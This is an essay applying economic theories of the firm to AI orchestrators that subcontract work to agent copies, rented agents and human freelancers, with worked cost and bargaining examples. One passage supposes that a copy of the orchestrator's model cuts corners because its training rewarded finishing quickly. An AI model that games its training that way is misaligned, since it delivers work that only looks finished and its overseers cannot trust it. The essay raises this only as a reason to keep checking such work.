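# The theory of the firm as a guide to when an AI absorbs the agents it subcontracts

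## Why firms have boundaries, and what the AI case looks like

The theory of the firm is the branch of economics that explains why companies exist and what determines where one ends and another begins. Economists developed it to explain human businesses such as factories, coal mines and insurance sales forces. An AI agent is a program that takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out with little supervision. The theory also applies to AI agents that hand parts of their work to other agents or to people, as some now do. Like a factory owner, such an agent must choose between buying a piece of work from an outsider and having it done under its own direction. If the agent gives an outsider enough direction, it can be hard to tell whether the outsider is still separate from it.

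When Coase wrote *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), economists described a system in which prices direct everything: if labour earns more in X than in Y, workers move from Y to X until the difference disappears. Inside a company, however, a workman moves from department Y to department X because someone orders him to. Coase borrowed D. H. Robertson's description of firms as "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation", and asked why they exist if prices could in principle coordinate all production. He also asked why, if direction saves the cost of dealing in markets, one big firm does not carry on all production.

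Coase rejected three other explanations for why firms exist. He doubted that people join firms because they enjoy taking orders and will accept lower pay to do so, since many people want to be their own master. He also argued that the division of labour doesn't require a manager, because prices already coordinate it. The American economist Frank Knight had traced the firm to uncertainty, arguing that a few confident people guarantee wages to the cautious and direct their work in exchange. Coase objected that people with good judgement can sell it as advice, and that contractors routinely accept a guaranteed sum for a job without anyone directing their work. The form of payment is therefore poor evidence of who is inside a firm, and that will be true of software agents too.

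### Two answers

Coase's answer was that using a market costs something. A buyer has to discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. When the buyer cannot yet know what it will need, it is cheaper to agree a wage once and settle the details later by instruction. Economists call the cost of dealing with a separate party (finding it, agreeing terms, explaining the task, checking the result, settling disputes) a transaction cost. Directing work inside a firm has internal coordination costs, such as supervision, lost information and people working at cross purposes. Coase expected these costs to rise as a manager takes on more, so a firm grows until directing one more task would cost as much as buying it on the market.

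The other answer is that a firm's boundaries depend on who holds the rights to control assets. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define a firm as the assets it owns or controls. No contract covers every case, so somebody must have the right to decide how an asset is used when the contract doesn't say. They call such rights residual control rights, and define ownership of an asset as holding them. Their simplest example is a publisher and a printer who have agreed on a number of copies. If the publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable, the owner of the press decides whether to have one.

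Grossman and Hart arrived at this by objecting to the cost account. Suppose a supplier drives hard and wasteful bargains, and the customer buys her company to stop this. She is now an employee but just as self-interested as before, and the cost account didn't clearly explain why she would behave any better. Grossman and Hart were also not persuaded by Coase's explanation that a firm stops growing because one manager's capacity is limited, since the owner can always hire another manager.

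Hart (2017) contrasted the two schools in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*. For Coase, and for Oliver Williamson, who developed the cost account from the 1970s onwards, a firm is defined by authority over people, while for Hart it is defined by control over things other than people. If a coal mine's manager is indispensable, buying the mine gains the buyer little, because the manager can still demand high pay as an employee. An AI agent fits this contrast badly because the trained model that does its work is also an asset that somebody owns and can copy. The same company may have authority over the agent and own the model, or these may belong to two different companies.

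### The terms for the AI case

An *orchestrator* is an AI system that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents or people, and assembles the results. Its *operator* is the person or company that runs it and holds the legal rights over it. The two need separate names because the orchestrator has no legal standing. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that AI agents have nothing like the identity and registration systems that let people and companies use the courts, so any right an orchestrator exercises belongs to its operator. A *subcontracted agent* is an AI agent or a person that does part of the orchestrator's task and began as a separate party.

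An *incomplete contract* is an agreement or instruction that does not settle every case that may arise. Nearly all agreements and instructions are incomplete in this sense. "Produce the monthly report" leaves open what to do when two sources give different figures for the same month. Hadfield and Koh apply the same comparison to model training, where a developer specifying what to reward can no more list every case than a lawyer drafting a contract can. They also expect instructions to become more general. Their example is Mustafa Suleyman's proposed test of whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Such an instruction leaves almost everything that matters unsettled, so a great deal depends on who makes those decisions.

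An *outside option* is what a party can obtain if it walks away. Hart illustrates it with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine. Ten years later, the mine can supply high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract happens to allow it. The plant can ask for cleaner coal, but the mine can charge heavily for the change because coal from anywhere else would be very expensive to bring in. If the plant had been equally distant from several mines, it would have paid more for transport every year but could have bought from another mine.

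### Three senses of "inside"

The plainest sense of a firm's boundary is legal. Coase quotes the English test that distinguishes a servant from an independent contractor. A master may tell a servant when to work, what work to do and how to do it, while a contractor owes only a result. Software cannot sign an employment contract, so for an AI agent the legal question becomes which company owns or licenses it and who is responsible for what it does. Hadfield and Koh discuss two arrangements, which they treat as choices still to be made. One would register every agent that enters into a contract to a legally accountable person or company. The other would grant agents legal personhood, with assets in their own name that a court could seize.

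An agent can also be inside *by cost*, meaning that direction has replaced bargaining because direction is cheaper. This is a matter of degree, and Coase wrote in a footnote that nobody can draw a hard and fast line between a firm and something short of one. A department store may allot floor space to its sections by order, or let them bid for it. In the Lancashire cotton industry, a weaver could rent power and a place to work, and get looms and yarn on credit. The weaver was dealing in a market at almost every step, even though the arrangement might have looked like a factory job.

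Judged *by control*, an agent is inside when someone else has the final say over the assets it cannot work without. Grossman and Hart give the example of an insurance company, which may sell policies through employees or independent agents. They consider the important difference to be that the independent agent owns the client list. If the company owned the list and every other important asset, they would count the "independent" sales force as exactly as integrated as one made up of employees. Their shoemaking example separates control from pay. Much of the trade moved from workers' homes to factories in the eighteenth century. Even if workers earned the same piece rate in both places, the firm was more integrated in the factory because it owned more of the machines there.

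*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) treats ownership as a single power, the ability to exclude others from an asset. The owner of a client list, for example, decides who may see it. This also gives the owner some influence over people, since anyone who expects to need the list has a reason to please its owner.

This version applies quite directly to software. An orchestrator that issues an agent's passwords and can revoke them has the power to exclude, even though it owns nothing. Grossman and Hart "virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control", so extending their theory to an orchestrator is a smaller step than it looks. But courts enforce an owner's rights, while nothing comparable protects an orchestrator's control of the passwords, which the operator may take back at any moment. The nearest human parallel is probably a board of directors,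 which runs a company on authority delegated by its shareholders.

*Absorption* is a change in this third sense. A subcontracted agent has been absorbed when it can no longer, in practice, refuse or take its work elsewhere, and so works as part of the orchestrator. Its legal position may not have changed.

The senses affect one another. Coase observed that a sales tax tends to make firms larger, because it applies to a sale between two firms but not to the same transfer within one firm. A rule that made operators liable for agents they hire but not for agents they own, or the reverse, would probably shift the boundary too.

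### Why an AI's edge moves

A human worker has a body and a company has a legal registration to mark where it ends, but an AI agent has neither. The same trained model can run as a thousand copies at once, and each copy acts on the world only through the accounts and tools it has access to. One natural way to define such an agent's boundary is by what it controls.

*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes a formal way to draw such boundaries. Active inference is a theory of how agents perceive and act. It separates an agent from its surroundings with a *Markov blanket*, the set of variables through which all statistical influence between the two must pass. Sensory variables carry influence inwards, and active variables carry it outwards. Once the state of the blanket is known, knowing more about the surroundings doesn't help predict what happens inside. The blanket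 need not coincide with a body. The paper raises the question of where the boundary lies when a skilled craftsman works with specialised tools, and cites the philosophers Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, for whom the boundary of a mind is "negotiable and can move inwards and outwards over time". By this reasoning, when an orchestrator starts directing another agent, that agent may become part of it.

That is suggestive, but less conclusive than it seems. The paper calls the boundary between agent and environment controversial. Unlike a craftsman's chisel, which only the craftsman uses, a rented agent may work for dozens of others. A statistical boundary marks where influence passes, but not whether the thing on the other side could leave, which the economics of outside options addresses.

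There is also reason to expect AI to move the boundary of the firm a long way. Coase asked why one big firm does not carry out all production. Hadfield and Koh apply his question to AI agents and suggest that the obstacles to unlimited growth may be human ones. People share what they know slowly, and most dislike work, whereas AI agents can exchange information almost instantly and might be trained not to shirk. This is a conjecture in a survey chapter, unsupported by measurement, and the chapter also warns that nobody can be sure what an AI agent is optimising. Coase noted in 1937 that an invention such as the telephone lowers the cost of buying as well as the cost of directing work, so it may shrink firms or enlarge them. Agents on opposite sides of a market already deal with each other. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes customer-service agents that handle refunds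 and account changes, and reports that a growing share of those sending them requests are agents or AI browsers acting for consumers.

The boundary between an AI and the agents it subcontracts determines how many independent decision-makers there are. Ten agents that can each refuse an instruction provide ten chances to stop a bad one. Once all ten lose that power, only one independent decision-maker remains, no matter how many companies formally own the agents.

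### A market report with four helpers

Suppose a company, the operator, sells a monthly report on the market for electric delivery vans. Its orchestrator has a standing instruction to produce the report. Each month, it splits the job into parts and sends them to four kinds of helper.

Helper A is a batch of fresh copies of the orchestrator's own model. The orchestrator starts a copy for each chapter, gives it the figures and an outline, keeps the draft, and deletes the copy. Nothing carries over to the next month, and no copy has worked for anyone else.

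Helper B is a data-extraction agent that the company rents from another firm. It reads dealers' price lists and vehicle registration statistics and returns clean tables. Its owner rents it to many customers, sets the terms of use, and has built it to turn down jobs that break those terms. The orchestrator can tell it which tables to produce but cannot change how it works. Either company can end the arrangement at the end of any month.

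Helper C does similar work to B and began on the same terms, but with a different owner. A year later, all the notes it carries from job to job come from jobs the orchestrator gave it. The orchestrator also issued the passwords and access keys C uses to reach its databases, and C's few other customers all found it through the orchestrator. The rental contract has not changed, and on paper the owner can still withdraw C at a month's notice. Both companies signed the contract before any notes existed, and it has no clause on who keeps them.

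Helper D is a freelance human analyst. She reads the drafts, calls people she knows in the trade, and writes the chapter on what is likely to happen next. The orchestrator sends her instructions by message, and the company pays her fee. In an ordinary month she speaks to nobody who works there. The contacts are her own. She could decline a month's work, but she would lose that month's fee.

The orchestrator sends all four helpers similar messages, each with a task description, some files and a deadline. Someone who read only those messages would have trouble telling the helpers apart.

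## Transaction costs: when an orchestrator does a task itself and when it buys it

By Coase's rule, a firm stops growing when doing the next task itself would cost as much as buying it. The cost of buying is the supplier's price plus the transaction cost. The cost of doing the task inside includes any problems it causes for existing tasks, such as extra checking or a longer wait for the manager's attention. The rule compares the costs of the next task, not average costs, so an organisation may handle its first ten tasks very cheaply and still do better to buy the thirty-first.

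### A worked boundary

The orchestrator that writes the monthly van report needs many small tables. It can give a table to helper A, a fresh copy of its own model, or to helper B, an extraction agent that its operator rents from another company. Suppose, using invented figures, that the next table costs 4 + 0.1*n* dollars to produce in-house, where *n* is the number of tasks the orchestrator is already directing. Running the copy costs 4 dollars. The other 0.1*n* is the cost of internal coordination, which rises because every extra draft has to agree with the others. B charges 5 dollars, and finding, briefing and checking B adds 2, so a bought table costs 7 dollars however many the orchestrator buys.

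If the orchestrator already does ten tasks itself, the next one costs 5 to do internally and 7 to buy, so it should do that task itself. Once it does thirty, the next one costs 7 either way, so the boundary lies at thirty. Now suppose better communication halves the transaction cost, and then that it also halves the rate at which internal cost grows.

| Case | Next task done inside | Next task bought | Boundary |
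|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 4 + 0.1*n* | 5 + 2 | 30 |
| Transaction cost halved | 4 + 0.1*n* | 5 + 1 | 20 |
| Growth of internal cost halved as well | 4 + 0.05*n* | 5 + 1 | 40 |

The boundary is the price plus the transaction cost, minus the basic cost of doing the task inside, all divided by the growth in internal cost per task. At the start that is (5 + 2 − 4) ÷ 0.1, or 30. Halving the transaction cost lowers the boundary to 20, while halving the growth rate raises it to 60. In this example the growth rate only has to fall by a third, from 0.1 to about 0.067, to cancel the effect of halving the transaction cost.

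Cheaper communication is therefore not enough reason to expect smaller organisations. Coase made the same point about the telephone, and decades of improvement in communication have not broken the economy up into tiny firms. An AI agent that can read a supplier's terms in a second can also read thirty internal drafts in a few more seconds. Hadfield and Koh suggest that such internal savings could let one firm hold a much wider set of capabilities. Predicting which way the firm's boundary will move requires knowing whether the cost of using the market or the cost of coordinating work internally falls faster, and for which tasks.

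### Which transactions move inside

The example takes the transaction cost of 2 as given. Oliver Williamson tried to explain why the cost is high for some purchases and low for others. He assumed that people cannot foresee everything or write it all down, which economists call bounded rationality, and that some will mislead or exploit a partner when it benefits them, which he called opportunism. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a paper on who answers for work done by AI agents, summarizes his theory as saying that integration becomes attractive when buying exposes a firm to hazards that contracts cannot resolve.

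The most important of these hazards comes from relationship-specific investment, meaning effort or money that is worth more inside one relationship than anywhere else. A buyer that could choose among many suppliers before investing may afterwards have only one worth dealing with, and that supplier can use the buyer's dependence to demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) describes how it could happen to a company that sells a specialised AI service through another company's orchestrator. The seller fits its software to that orchestrator's way of calling tools, adapts its permissions to the orchestrator's identity system and tunes its product to be picked by the orchestrator's ranking. Most of this work would be worth little elsewhere. The orchestrator's operator can later send the traffic to a competitor, or alter its ranking criteria,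 without changing the contract.

Uncertainty makes such dependence more dangerous. If the report's readers suddenly want figures on battery size, the instructions to B have to change, and each change gives B's owner a chance to ask for more. Uncertainty does little harm when several suppliers can do the job equally well, because a customer whose needs change can go to another one. The combination of changing needs and an irreplaceable supplier therefore favours direction over bargaining.

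Frequency matters because organising work internally usually has a fixed cost. If the operator spent $600 on building its own extraction tool and saved $3 a table, it would need 200 tables to break even. A company that needs such tables once a year should rent. For helper A the fixed cost is close to nothing, since the orchestrator only has to start another copy of itself. Frequency should therefore matter less for work the orchestrator's model already does well, and about as much as before for work that needs a special tool or data that somebody has to collect.

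Opportunism is harder to apply to software. B earns no money for itself, but its owner does, and an owner who charges by the query has a reason to build an agent that makes many queries. A copy of the orchestrator has no separate owner, but it may still cut corners if its training rewarded finishing quickly, much as Grossman and Hart's supplier stays self-interested after becoming an employee. Using a copy therefore removes the conflict between two companies' interests, but the copy's work still needs checking.

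Economists have tested this account's claim about relationship-specific investment on industrial data. In 1982 Kirk Monteverde and David Teece studied 133 components used by General Motors and Ford, counting a component as made in-house if the company produced at least 80 per cent of what it used. They expected the companies to make the parts that had taken a lot of engineering to develop, because a supplier that does the engineering learns things its rivals don't know and becomes expensive to replace. The companies were more likely to make such parts themselves, and the relationship was statistically significant. But engineering effort is only a proxy for dependence on a supplier. A part that is hard to engineer is also likely to be hard to describe in a contract and inspect, so the result fits several explanations of why buying was expensive.

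Paul Joskow's 1987 study measured dependence more directly. He compared how long nearly 300 contracts between coal suppliers and American electricity companies lasted. Power plants beside the mine that supplied them, like the plant in Hart's example, had considerably longer contracts than other plants. Contracts also ran longer when they covered more coal per year. The companies had protected themselves by committing in advance, without necessarily merging.

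B's monthly terms are roughly what Joskow's result would predict for a supplier that is easy to replace. Helper C has the same terms, although its year of notes is useful mainly to this orchestrator. A short contract usually indicates independence, but C's was set before it built up those notes, so it doesn't reflect the dependence that followed.

### What makes up the transaction cost

Coase later listed transaction costs in *The Problem of Social Cost*, as quoted in course notes from San José State University. Except for inspection, they are all costs of making a deal. But much of the cost of using an outsider comes from explaining the work and changing it halfway through. For an AI agent, it is useful to divide the total into the costs of finding a subcontractor, conveying context, keeping the freedom to redirect the work, and verifying the result.

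Search is the transaction cost that agents most obviously reduce. An agent can ask a hundred suppliers for quotes at once and read all the answers. But if everyone does this, suppliers receive far more requests than they can answer properly, and sorting serious offers from automatic ones adds a new transaction cost.

Conveying context means giving the outsider whatever it needs to know. Some of this is formatting. Hydari and Muzaffar give the example of one component that writes dates with the month first while another expects the year first, and they treat agreeing on such things as what is left of bargaining once the commercial terms are standard. Agents are good at translating between formats. It is harder to pass on what an experienced colleague would already know, such as that one dealer's list prices are always too high. A company may also be unwilling to tell an outsider everything,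 which is why contractors sign confidentiality agreements.

Helper A shows that working inside the firm doesn't remove this cost. A fresh copy reads instructions the same way the orchestrator does and raises no confidentiality problem between companies. But it remembers nothing from last month, so the orchestrator has to explain the unreliable dealer every time, whereas an ordinary employee would have learned this once. In this one respect, helper C, which is formally outside the firm, is better informed than helper A, which is plainly inside it.

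An open-ended employment contract lets an employer redirect a worker as needs change. A contractor has agreed to a defined piece of work, may want to renegotiate if it changes, and has other customers to consider. If the orchestrator notices halfway through the month that the registration office has revised its figures, it can tell every copy of A to mark the affected numbers. B returns the tables it was built to return, and its owner decides whether it can also mark revisions.

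How easily the orchestrator can verify work depends on the task. It can check B's registration table quickly by adding up the regions and comparing the sum with the published national total, so the table is easy to buy. Nobody can check a forecast of next year's van sales before next year. Original research is even harder to buy by specification, because part of the work is finding out which question to ask. This helps to explain why companies mostly sell each other packaged products with a standard description, and hire people for work that nobody can describe in advance. Lawyers are an exception: clients buy open-ended advice from them because the need is occasional, the stakes are high, and a licence partly replaces checking the work.

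Suppose the 2 dollars in the example consist of 0.2 for search, 0.6 for context, 0.4 for lost freedom to redirect and 0.8 for verification. If agents made search free, the boundary would move only from 30 to 28, whereas free verification would move it to 22. The boundary may therefore depend more on less visible costs, such as verification, than on search and negotiation. Forecasts about AI and the size of firms often start from search and negotiation because agents are visibly good at them.

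Checking that a result is correct may also not be enough. *Redrawing the AI Map* points out that work produced with AI can become an act of the organisation that uses it, which somebody may later have to defend. One company may own the extraction agent while another owns the records needed to defend its tables. A buyer who has to answer for the tables will pay for those records or for repeating the work, which adds to the cost of buying.

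### The forecasts of unbundling

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics working paper, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce transaction costs dramatically. They think agents might learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost, and they expect large shifts in what firms make and buy once agents do these tasks well. The paper is more cautious than its title, which suggests an economy in which using markets costs almost nothing. It leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question, and it lists congestion and deliberately obscured prices among the new frictions agents could create.

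Some companies that supply agents train their own foundation models, the large general models on which agents run, while others adapt models trained by others. Shahidi and colleagues regard it as an open question whether successful suppliers will have to train models as well as adapt them. If they do, the agent industry is likely to become as concentrated as the model industry already is. Buyers could then have only a handful of companies to buy from, even if transaction costs were very low.

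In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) forecast a "Great Unbundling" in which large integrated companies lose ground to small specialised agents in fields where knowledge changes quickly. A thin layer of shared standards would connect these agents to the user. Klein and Wieczorek disclose in the paper that they founded a company that builds infrastructure for this market. Their argument starts with the number of connections between suppliers. If ten software suppliers each need a custom link to every other, there are 45 links to maintain, and a hundred suppliers need 4,950. If each supplier connects once to a common standard, such as the Model Context Protocol for linking AI models to tools, the numbers are ten and a hundred.

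The remaining cost is checking, and the forecast depends on it. For a job that involves *k* suppliers, Klein and Wieczorek write this cost as *bk*^γ + *dqk*². The first term covers checks on each supplier's work separately. If the same tests can serve many jobs, γ is below one and this term grows more slowly than *k*. The second term covers checks that the suppliers' results agree, where *q* is the share of suppliers whose work has to agree. If *b* = *d* = 1, γ = 0.5 and *q* = 0.1, going from four suppliers to sixteen raises the cost of the separate checks from 2 to 4 and the cost of the cross-checks from 1.6 to 25.6.

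The van report has this problem in a small way. Each chapter uses the number of vans sold, so if B revises that number, somebody must check every chapter. Klein and Wieczorek therefore limit their forecast of unbundling to cases where agents mostly read data or make reversible changes. They do not expect it for bank ledgers or safety-critical control systems, where everything has to agree at all times. They acknowledge that they assert γ to be below one without deriving it, and that nobody has yet tested the forecast against long-run data on firm sizes. Their early evidence is anecdotal, such as reports that connecting a new tool through the common protocol takes little effort.

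The paper also addresses the objection that AI makes internal direction cheaper too. It replies that a company specialising in tracking changes in the law can spread the cost of keeping up to date over hundreds of clients, while a company that does this for itself bears the whole cost. This favours buying where rules change every week. In logistics, manufacturing and other fields where knowledge is more stable, the paper predicts that AI will instead make large firms larger. This is a plausible way to decide between the two effects, but it assumes that the specialist's advantage doesn't pass to whichever company trains the best general model.

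Klein and Wieczorek name four ways in which control could become central again:

- The layer of shared standards could turn into a gatekeeper, if one company comes to control identity, routing, reputation or prices.
- Users could find constantly changing interfaces too tiring, so that coordination becomes a burden on people.
- Liability could keep the cost of each action high. A one per cent chance of a $10,000 mistake costs $100 on average, however cheap computing becomes.
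- Mid-sized firms could survive by selling accountability, doing little of the work but taking the blame when it goes wrong.

They consider the gatekeeper and the concentration of liability especially likely to occur together, since a company that controls the routing has good reason to take over liability as well and charge for it. Even their version of success is less dispersed than the word "unbundling" suggests, with a few very large orchestrators, a long tail of specialised agents, and the integrated firms in between squeezed out. There would be more companies, though possibly fewer that decide where the work goes.

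Hydari and Muzaffar think the gatekeeper is likely to appear even if the standards remain open. An open protocol lets a specialist connect to any orchestrator, but the orchestrator's operator still decides which tool its agent tries first. The operator can also build its own substitute, or learn from the traffic which specialist functions are in demand and where they fail. None of this requires a contract with the specialist. Klein and Wieczorek hope that open standards will make connecting tools a commodity before anyone can monopolise it, so the two papers disagree about how well open standards protect against a gatekeeper. Hydari and Muzaffar have the more concrete case, because OpenAI featured a plugin from the software company Wolfram in 2023 and later discontinued plugins altogether, and Wolfram had no power to stop it.

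Hydari and Muzaffar's forecast depends on the kind of task. Work that is easy to check and for which someone else can take responsibility, such as B's data extraction, can become a component that any orchestrator calls. An audit opinion should stay with a firm that keeps the evidence and signs the opinion. Many companies will have both kinds of work, and the division may change as regulators and customers accept new ways of checking. Hydari and Muzaffar advise specialists to serve several orchestrators and keep direct contact with their customers.

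They also describe a cost to the organisation using the agents, which they call "rule debt". When business rules move out of managed systems and into prompts, somebody has to find and update each prompt whenever a rule changes, and make sure it doesn't contradict the others. In the numerical example, this cost would be part of the 0.1*n*, since more copies with their own instructions means more places where an old rule can survive. AI may therefore increase part of the internal cost it is supposed to reduce. There is also direct evidence that groups of agents fail in ways a single agent does not, and Imas, Koh and Legg have a formal model of what limits the size of such groups.

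### The same rule inside one system

Designers also have to decide how many parts the orchestrator's own model should have. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) proposes building AI systems from modules that compete for computing resources, so that the competition reveals what each module is worth. Chai then reverses Coase's question and asks why every parameter of a model shouldn't compete with every other. With that many competitors, running the competition would take far more computing power than the useful work. So parameters should form groups that coordinate internally and compete externally, and the boundary of a group should lie where one more step of internal coordination costs as much as one more step of competition.

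It is a neat extension, but the proposal makes little use of the rule. Chai settles on five modules (Exploration, Reasoning, Knowledge, Rules and Adaptation) from an earlier design that pairs them with the five elements of Chinese philosophy. Deriving a number from the marginal rule would require estimating how the two costs grow.

Guarraci (2026), in *From the Boundary of the Firm to the Boundary of the Agent*, tries to supply a formula. The paper is an unreviewed working paper from a company, Galatheus, and its simulation illustrates the mechanism without being fitted to data. Guarraci treats a person, a team, a supplier and a software agent as the same kind of thing, a unit that observes, decides and acts. For each arrangement one adds up the expected surprise (how badly the unit's picture of the world fits the facts), the expected loss from its actions, and the cost of coordination. Two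 units should merge when

surprise + loss + coordination cost, merged < surprise + loss + coordination cost, separate

and should split when the inequality runs the other way. The rule is almost true by definition, since it recommends whichever arrangement costs less overall. Its use is as a checklist, because it reminds a designer that a merger which improves decisions can still fail on the cost of running it.

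The square-root rule gives the number of groups that minimizes a system's total cost. Suppose the system has *N* parts and keeping each pair consistent costs *a*, so one undivided unit costs about *A* = *aN*². Dividing the parts into *m* equal groups reduces this to *A*/*m*, because parts in different groups no longer have to agree in detail. Each group also needs an interface to the rest, which costs *B*. The total, *A*/*m* + *Bm*, is lowest when *m* = √(*A*/*B*).

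With 40 parts, *a* = 1 and a cost of 100 per interface, *A* is 1,600 and the best number of groups is √(1,600/100) = 4. Each group has ten parts, and the total cost is 400 + 400 = 800. If software agents halve the cost of an interface to 50, the best number rises by about 41 per cent to 5.7, which in practice means six groups. Guarraci's conclusion that agents favour finer division follows only if nothing else changes. If agents also halve the cost of keeping pairs consistent inside a group, *A* falls to 800 and the best number is four again. As in the example with helpers A and B, the result depends on the relative cost of coordination within groups and between them.

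Guarraci states two further limits on the formula. It assumes that each group deals with only a few others. If every group must deal with every other, the square root becomes a cube root, and the best number in the original case drops from four to two. The formula also assumes that an interface carries all the information needed for a good decision. Where it can't, dividing the system makes its decisions worse, and interfaces that use fewer resources don't help unless they also carry more information. The van report, for example, would be worse if its orchestrator sent B's tables to the forecaster without the note that a dealer had changed its pricing.

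### Whether buying and merging become the same thing

If transaction costs approached zero, AI systems might specialise much further than people do. Human minds are unusually self-contained. Each person has a memory, a set of drives and a general ability to learn and plan, partly because our ancestors had to survive with little outside help. People can share thoughts through language, but only slowly. AI systems that could exchange skills and memories directly might each keep a few abilities and obtain the rest from others. The same fast connections would also make it easier for minds to merge.

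On one view, full outsourcing and full merger become indistinguishable once transaction costs are low enough. If every part has outsourced nearly all its functions and responds instantly to the others, an observer could describe the whole either as a market of extreme specialists or as one very large mind. The usual comparison is a liver cell, which has given up nearly everything a free-living cell does and trades with the rest of the body for what it needs, yet nobody thinks of the body as a market.

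The numerical example gives the idea only limited support, because the cheapest arrangement still depends on who can do the work for less. If the transaction cost and the growth of internal cost are both zero, a table costs 4 inside and 5 from B, so the orchestrator does everything itself. If B charged 3, the orchestrator would buy everything. The orchestrator has no reason to prefer one over the other only when the two costs are equal, and in that case the cost theory does not determine a boundary.

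On most days, the orchestrator could receive the same tables at the same moment, and produce an identical report, whether it runs a copy under its own direction or buys from B. The difference appears when it asks for a table that B's owner has built B to refuse, such as one that names individual buyers. The copy has no owner of its own to back a refusal, whereas B does, and low transaction costs strengthen that owner's position because a lost customer is cheap to replace. Low transaction costs alone don't take away anyone's outside option. A liver cell has no such option because it cannot survive outside the body or move to another one, and this is what makes it part of the body.

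The claim is nearly right if perfect coordination also means that every part has the same goals and the same information. Then no part ever wants to refuse, and ten of them asked for an opinion will all give the same answer, including the same mistake. Ten such agents would offer little more protection against a bad instruction than one. But this version assumes away the differences of interest and knowledge that made the parts separate to begin with. Faster communication doesn't remove differences of interest, since two companies that can talk instantly and for free may still disagree about the price.

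Separate companies can also act alike because of who owns them. Some people worry that index funds, which hold shares in many competing companies, weaken those companies' reasons to compete. The companies keep separate names and managers, and the cost of dealing between them hasn't changed.

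## Residual control: who decides what the instructions leave open

If a shared owner can change how two companies behave without changing the cost of dealing between them, ownership must matter for some other reason. Grossman and Hart looked for it in bargaining power. In their model, the two sides always reach an efficient agreement in the end, at no bargaining cost. Ownership still matters because each side must first decide how much to invest in the relationship without knowing its later terms.

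### From an open question to an investment

The model has two dates. At the first, the parties sign a contract and then invest, perhaps by training staff or adapting a machine. At the second, they learn what needs deciding and bargain over it. Grossman and Hart assume that nobody can write the later decisions into the contract, because too many situations might arise and each would need its own instructions. The parties can see each other's investments but can't prove them to a court, so the contract can't reward those investments either.

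The contract can specify who owns what, and the owner then decides everything it leaves open. In the example of the power plant beside the coal mine, the plant's boiler works badly with high-ash coal. If the power company owns the mine, it can order the miners to dig from a cleaner deposit. If the mining company owns the plant, it can order the engineers to modify the boiler. If the choice of deposit were the only thing likely to matter, the two companies could sensibly stay separate and sign a contract that lets the power company choose it. Grossman and Hart consider cases with so many such rights that it is cheaper to sell all the unlisted ones together.

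The owner seldom has to use its residual control. Once the problem is known, both sides can see which solution is cheapest, and one pays the other to accept it. But the size of the payment depends on each side's outside option, which is what it would get if the talks failed. The owner's outside option is better, so ownership determines how the two sides divide the value they have created. Someone who expects to keep only part of what an investment produces will invest less. This underinvestment is the damage done by hold-up, and it occurs even if nobody makes a threat.

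For the same reason, a company cannot avoid the problem by buying every supplier and promising to interfere only when doing so helps. Residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody managed to list, so the owner cannot make an enforceable promise about when it will refrain from using them. A purchased supplier's manager knows this, and so puts in less effort than before the sale.

### A worked example

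In an example with invented figures, suppose the developer of a specialist agent invests *i* in adapting it to one orchestrator's work, and the orchestrator's operator invests *j* in reorganising its own work around the agent. The investments cost *i*²/2 and *j*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. Together the two companies produce a value of 8*i* + 4*j*. Both depend on one key asset, say the agent's trained model together with its accumulated notes.

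If the developer holds the asset, the developer can take it elsewhere and earn 4*i*, while the operator alone earns nothing. Agreeing is worth an extra 4*i* + 4*j*, which they split equally. The developer receives 4*i* plus half the gain, or 6*i* + 2*j*. Each unit of *i* earns the developer 6, so it invests until the next unit costs 6, at *i* = 6. The operator receives 2*i* + 2*j*, so it stops at *j* = 2. They produce 56 at a cost of 20, for a net value of 36.

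If the operator holds the asset, it can earn 2*j* alone and the developer can earn nothing alone. The developer then receives 4*i* + *j* and invests 4, while the operator receives 4*i* + 3*j* and invests 3. The net value falls to 31.5. The maximum is 40, which would require the developer to invest 8 and the operator 4. Neither arrangement reaches it because each party pays the whole cost of its investment but shares the benefit.

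Each party's investment works out to the average of what one more unit adds inside the relationship and what it adds outside. For the developer, that is (8 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6 when it holds the asset and (8 + 0) ÷ 2 = 4 when it doesn't. Grossman and Hart's general model also gives the two equal weight, and they remark that this is odd because the outcome without a deal never occurs.

| Who can use the asset without the other's consent | Developer invests | Operator invests | Net value |
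|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 2 | 30 |
| Operator | 4 | 3 | 31.5 |
| Developer | 6 | 2 | 36 |
| Both, each with its own copy | 6 | 3 | 37.5 |
| Best possible | 8 | 4 | 40 |

Control should therefore go to the party whose investment matters more. Here that is the developer, whose units are worth 8 each against the operator's 4. If the two companies swapped all their figures, operator control would produce 36 and developer control 31.5. Grossman and Hart also identify cases that need no arithmetic. Two companies should stay separate if each depends mainly on decisions about its own assets. If one of them is hardly affected by how the assets are used, the other should control everything.

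If the parties bargain over ownership at the start, they should reach the better arrangement. Holding the asset raises the developer's net gain by 11, from 11 to 22, and the operator's by only 6.5, from 14 to 20.5, so the operator cannot offer enough to buy it. But if control moves without a sale, the developer may invest less in future. Suppose the operator gains control of the asset after the developer has invested 6 and the operator 2. The developer's share of the 56 drops from 40 to 26. The total is unaffected this time, but a developer that expects the same thing again will invest only 4. Helper C's owner faces this risk because it never sold the notes and its contract doesn't mention them.

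The row for two copies has no equivalent in coal mining. A company can copy a model or a file of notes, so both parties can have an outside option at once, and in this example that beats exclusive control by either. This advantage may disappear if the developer and the operator would sell to the same customers, because competition would make each copy worth less to its holder.

### People and machines that own nothing

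Hart and Moore extended the theory to employees. In their example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would add 240 to the value of a yacht cruise, and only one customer, a tycoon, would pay for it. The skipper is easy to replace. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both of them. He expects to get 80, a third of the 240, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains with him alone and expects 120, so learning the cuisine is worthwhile.

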